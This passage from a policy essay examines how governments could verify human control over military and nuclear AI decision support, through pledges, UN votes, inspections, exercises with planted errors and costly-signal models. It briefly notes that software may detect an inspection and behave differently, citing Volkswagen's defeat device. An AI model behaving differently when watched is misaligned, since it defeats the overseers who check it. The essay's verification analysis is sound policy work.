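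The broadest set of promises is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. It had 32 endorsers by 1 November that year, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The number has since grown to about sixty, but China and Russia have not endorsed it. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the text, which lists ten measures and is not legally binding.

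One of the ten measures comes close to addressing how much people rely on AI. Under it, endorsers should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A military could train every officer and still have commanders who accept nearly all the software's advice. Another measure calls for design methods and data that a state's "relevant defense personnel" can audit, but it gives foreigners no access. Endorsers also agree to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate.

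On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command network in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to tell other governments how they carry them out, where this would not harm their national security. The preamble mentions automation bias and distorted decision-making, but the demands do not define oversight or limit the weight an officer may give to a machine's advice.

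The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea all voted against it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained. On the same day the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold further informal talks in Geneva on military AI in general. The United States and Russia voted against that text too, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

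| Text | Date | What it promises or demands | What it contains on the weight given to AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese statement | 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, final text November 2023 | Ten measures, including testing, training and oversight by senior officials | Training against automation bias, with no limit on reliance |
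| UN resolution on nuclear command | 1 December 2025 (118–9–44) | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Concern about automation bias, with no limit on reliance |
| UN resolution on military AI | 1 December 2025 (167–5–5) | More talks in Geneva | Nothing |

These votes are a poor guide to what governments intend. The resolution on nuclear command cites the 2024 American pledge and French and British policy, but all three governments voted against it. They may have objected to the forum, to a demand from states without nuclear weapons, or to the passages on disarmament. A Chinese analyst who took the American vote as a retreat from human control would be inferring too much from it.

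Diplomats made little progress in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Their agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but a person could stay involved by approving every recommendation.

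A simulation by the European Leadership Network, a group of former and future officials, illustrates the gap. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how workshop participants went through the same invented nuclear crisis three times. In the first round they had only ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. In the second they faced AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and in the third they also received warnings about where bias might creep in. Participants trusted the AI when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it did not. One comment was that "the AI gave us confidence". Participants made every decision themselves, so they would have kept any of the pledges above, even where the software hardened a view they already held. The findings come from participants' reflections on a prototype, so they suggest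 a problem but do not measure its size.

### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors could check Cold War arms agreements because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year, and each could monitor silos and bases by satellite between visits. An inspector checking for human control would have to examine the software and the habits of the people who use it.

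Software can change within minutes, so a headquarters could run a version that requires an officer's approval while inspectors are present and replace it that evening with one that doesn't. The software may also change its own behaviour during an inspection. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them.

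A partial remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so inspectors could record it on one visit and compare it on the next. But anyone can copy a program, and a second version could be running, undetected by satellites, on a server that inspectors do not know about.

Even complete access to the software would not show a rival how carefully commanders review its recommendations. Suppose the logs show that commanders approved 97 percent of them. The commanders may have approved almost everything without thinking, or the software may have been right 97 percent of the time and the commanders may have caught every error. An inspector could distinguish these cases only by finding out which recommendations were wrong.

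Trust in a system also changes while the software stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods", when users think a new technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. Inspectors who visited a sceptical staff during a trust gap could write a report that was accurate at the time but badly out of date two years later.

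Governments might do better to verify specific features of AI systems than human control in general. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that states interpret human control very differently and suggests that nuclear powers identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. One such feature might be a connection that would let a warning program pass a launch order to missiles without a person. Engineers could at least inspect a cable or communications link, though they could not be sure they had found every one.

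### When a disclosure is believable

When inspectors can't confirm that people make the decisions, a rival may still learn something from what a state is willing to reveal because, as Fearon argued, governments have reasons to hide private information. Georgetown's CSET sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds. A state can make a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break. It can bear costs at the start, for example by building test facilities, or over time through regular verification. It can also bear costs that it may later recover, for example by making its models easier to interpret, which helps its own officers too.

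Spending money is not enough to show that people make the decisions. A test facility, for example, costs the same whether commanders heed its results or ignore them. A state needs to take a step that would cost it more if people were not deciding.

Suppose a state gains 5 from being believed, because its rival will then be less likely to strike out of fear. A state with real human control loses 3 by opening its procedures to inspection, mostly in staff time and minor secrets. Its net gain is 5 − 3 = 2, so it invites the inspectors. A state without human control would lose 8, because it would have to invent a review process and train officers to act it out, or let the inspectors discover that there was none. Its net result would be 5 − 8 = −3, so it keeps the inspectors out. The rival can then conclude that a state that opens its procedures has human control.

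Suppose the inspectors would also learn which units are slow and which sensors fail in bad weather. The loss from inspection for the state with real human control rises to 6, and its net payoff becomes 5 − 6 = −1. Neither state opens its procedures, so the rival cannot treat a refusal as evidence that a state lacks real human control.

More generally, suppose a state gains *B* from being believed, and loses *h* by disclosing if it has human control and *n* if it does not. The signal works only if *h* < *B* < *n*.

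| Situation | Value of being believed | Cost with human control | Cost without it | Who discloses | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the rules on paper | 5 | 1 | 2 | Both | Nothing |
| Opening procedures to inspection | 5 | 3 | 8 | Only the state with human control | People decide |
| Inspection that also exposes weaknesses | 5 | 6 | 8 | Neither | Nothing |
| Inspection when war looks close | 9 | 3 | 8 | Both | Nothing |

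The last row is a reason to disclose early. Being believed is worth more as war approaches, and once it is worth more than 8, even a state without human control would gain by staging a show. A smaller rise in that value could help, though. If inspection exposes the honest state's weaknesses and lowers its payoff by 6, it will allow inspection once being believed is worth 7, while a state without human control still will not stage a show.

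In practice nobody knows these numbers, and a government could easily misjudge its rival's. The condition still helps compare proposals because it focuses the comparison on what a government would have to give up to fake each one.

### What a state could disclose

Doctrine and review procedures are the easiest evidence to publish and, on their own, the easiest to fake. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out who must review a system before development and fielding, but a government that ignored such rules could publish the same text. Detailed procedures are harder to fake. If a published procedure requires commanders to record a reason for every strike that software proposes, thousands of officers will know whether they do so, and some may talk. Anonymous officials told CNN how a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship nearly led to a boarding. A published rule is therefore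 better evidence of practice in a country where journalists can find such sources. Chinese officials have less to fear from leaks, so their doctrine will reassure Americans less even when it is accurate.

A military's testing methods reveal more than its rules because they show what it worries about. A state could explain how it checks whether staffs notice the software's mistakes without releasing the results or the data. Although this would be easy to do honestly, a state could also describe tests that it never runs. Sharing methods would therefore be useful mainly as preparation for joint tests, in which the other side could see the method at work. CNAS has proposed moving American and Chinese discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where specialists might settle such details.

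Foreign observers at exercises come closest to meeting the condition. Suppose a program gives a staff 100 recommendations, and the organisers have planted errors in 20 of them. A staff that rejects 16 of the 20 bad recommendations and 4 of the 80 good ones is checking the software. A staff that approves all 100 is not checking it, and neither is one that rejects 16 of the bad recommendations and 64 of the good ones, since it rejects 80 percent of both. Observers would need only these totals, not the targets or the sensor data, which would limit what an honest state has to reveal.

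A state could still prepare a few model headquarters for visitors. If it had 50 headquarters and trained 5 of them for show, visitors who chose one at random would get a trained one 10 percent of the time, and two visits would both reach trained ones less than 1 percent of the time. Random choice therefore makes faking difficult, and a state that trained all 50 to catch errors would have real human control. But an honest state would also have to open its weakest headquarters if visitors chose them, and the harm from exposing them may outweigh the benefit of being believed. The exercise also would not show how the same officers behave under fire.

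Accident reports are valuable because they describe how people treated a machine's output on a particular day. In August 1988, less than seven weeks after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the Pentagon published a censored version of the navy's investigation. It showed that the ship's system had tracked the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. A state that wanted to hide how its staffs treat software would find such candour painful. The credibility of such a report depends on the accident already being public, since a government can bury an incident that nobody else has noticed. Publication may also fail to persuade the victim, as when Iran went on calling the attack deliberate. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had published no comparable account of the strike on the school in Minab.

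Commitments that a leader would be embarrassed to break can work where a breach is easy to see. If a president promised that no uncrewed aircraft would carry nuclear weapons, a single photograph could expose a breach. But if the promise were that officers would think hard about a machine's advice, a government could break it for years without being caught. A new leader also faces less embarrassment for breaking a predecessor's promise, and Biden made the 2024 pledge about two months before leaving office. Trump's agreement with Xi in November 2026 makes the broader principle harder for his administration to drop, but only if others can tell that it has done so.

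None of these disclosures would fully show how much decision-makers rely on AI. Letting a rival observe exercises would reveal the most, especially if the observers could later compare what they saw with accident reports, but no government has publicly offered a rival this kind of access to its AI decision support. Allies could try observing each other's exercises first to find out what it reveals.

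### The case for keeping a rival guessing

Some strategists would advise against disclosing any of this. An enemy who learned that a staff needs six hours to review a plan could try to finish an attack before the review ends. A rival who knew that people make the decisions might try to kill them or cut off their communications. Inspectors could use what they learned to help their own side deceive the software. These risks give a military reason for secrecy even if it has nothing shameful to hide.

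Uncertainty may also deter. If a rival suspects that a machine might answer a provocation before anyone can stop it, the rival may not risk one. The economist Thomas Schelling described this as a threat that leaves something to chance. Such a threat can be useful to a state whose leaders would obviously prefer not to carry out a deliberate one.

Doubt about what a government intends is different from doubt about whether anyone is in control. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. Beijing does not know what an American president would decide, but it knows the decision would be the president's and can try to influence it with warnings, offers and concessions. If it doubted that anyone was in control, it could not know whether a concession would have any effect. Deterrence depends on the rival believing it will be safe if it holds back, and leaders who might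 not control their own forces can't promise that. The CSIS game, though small, suggests that such doubt can also lead a government under attack to hit harder.

Doubt about how heavily a rival relies on AI might be useful only within a narrow range. In the earlier example, a state strikes first once it thinks the chance of heavy reliance, *p*, exceeds 60 percent. Suppose the state is also considering a minor provocation. It would gain 2 if the rival's leaders stopped to think and lose 10 if a heavily reliant rival hit back at once. The state holds back if 10*p* is greater than 2 × (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above about 17 percent. Doubt therefore deters the provocation without inviting a first strike only while *p* is between about 17 and 60 percent.

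A state that deliberately creates doubt cannot keep its rival's estimate within that range. In the earlier example, one fast response was enough to push a mirror-imaging state's estimate past the upper limit.

The reply is weaker for a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. It may judge that an enemy who knows the state's leaders must make the decision will try to kill them first. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of that fear.

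A state could offer evidence that people make the decisions without revealing its intentions, reaction times or targets. It could disclose only that an officer of a named rank must approve each strike and can halt an attack already under way, and how often staffs in exercises catch errors planted in the software's recommendations. A rival would still not know what that officer would decide, but it would have better reason to think that a message could change the decision. The reaction times would be the hardest to protect, because observers who watched a staff reject 16 bad recommendations could also time how long it took.
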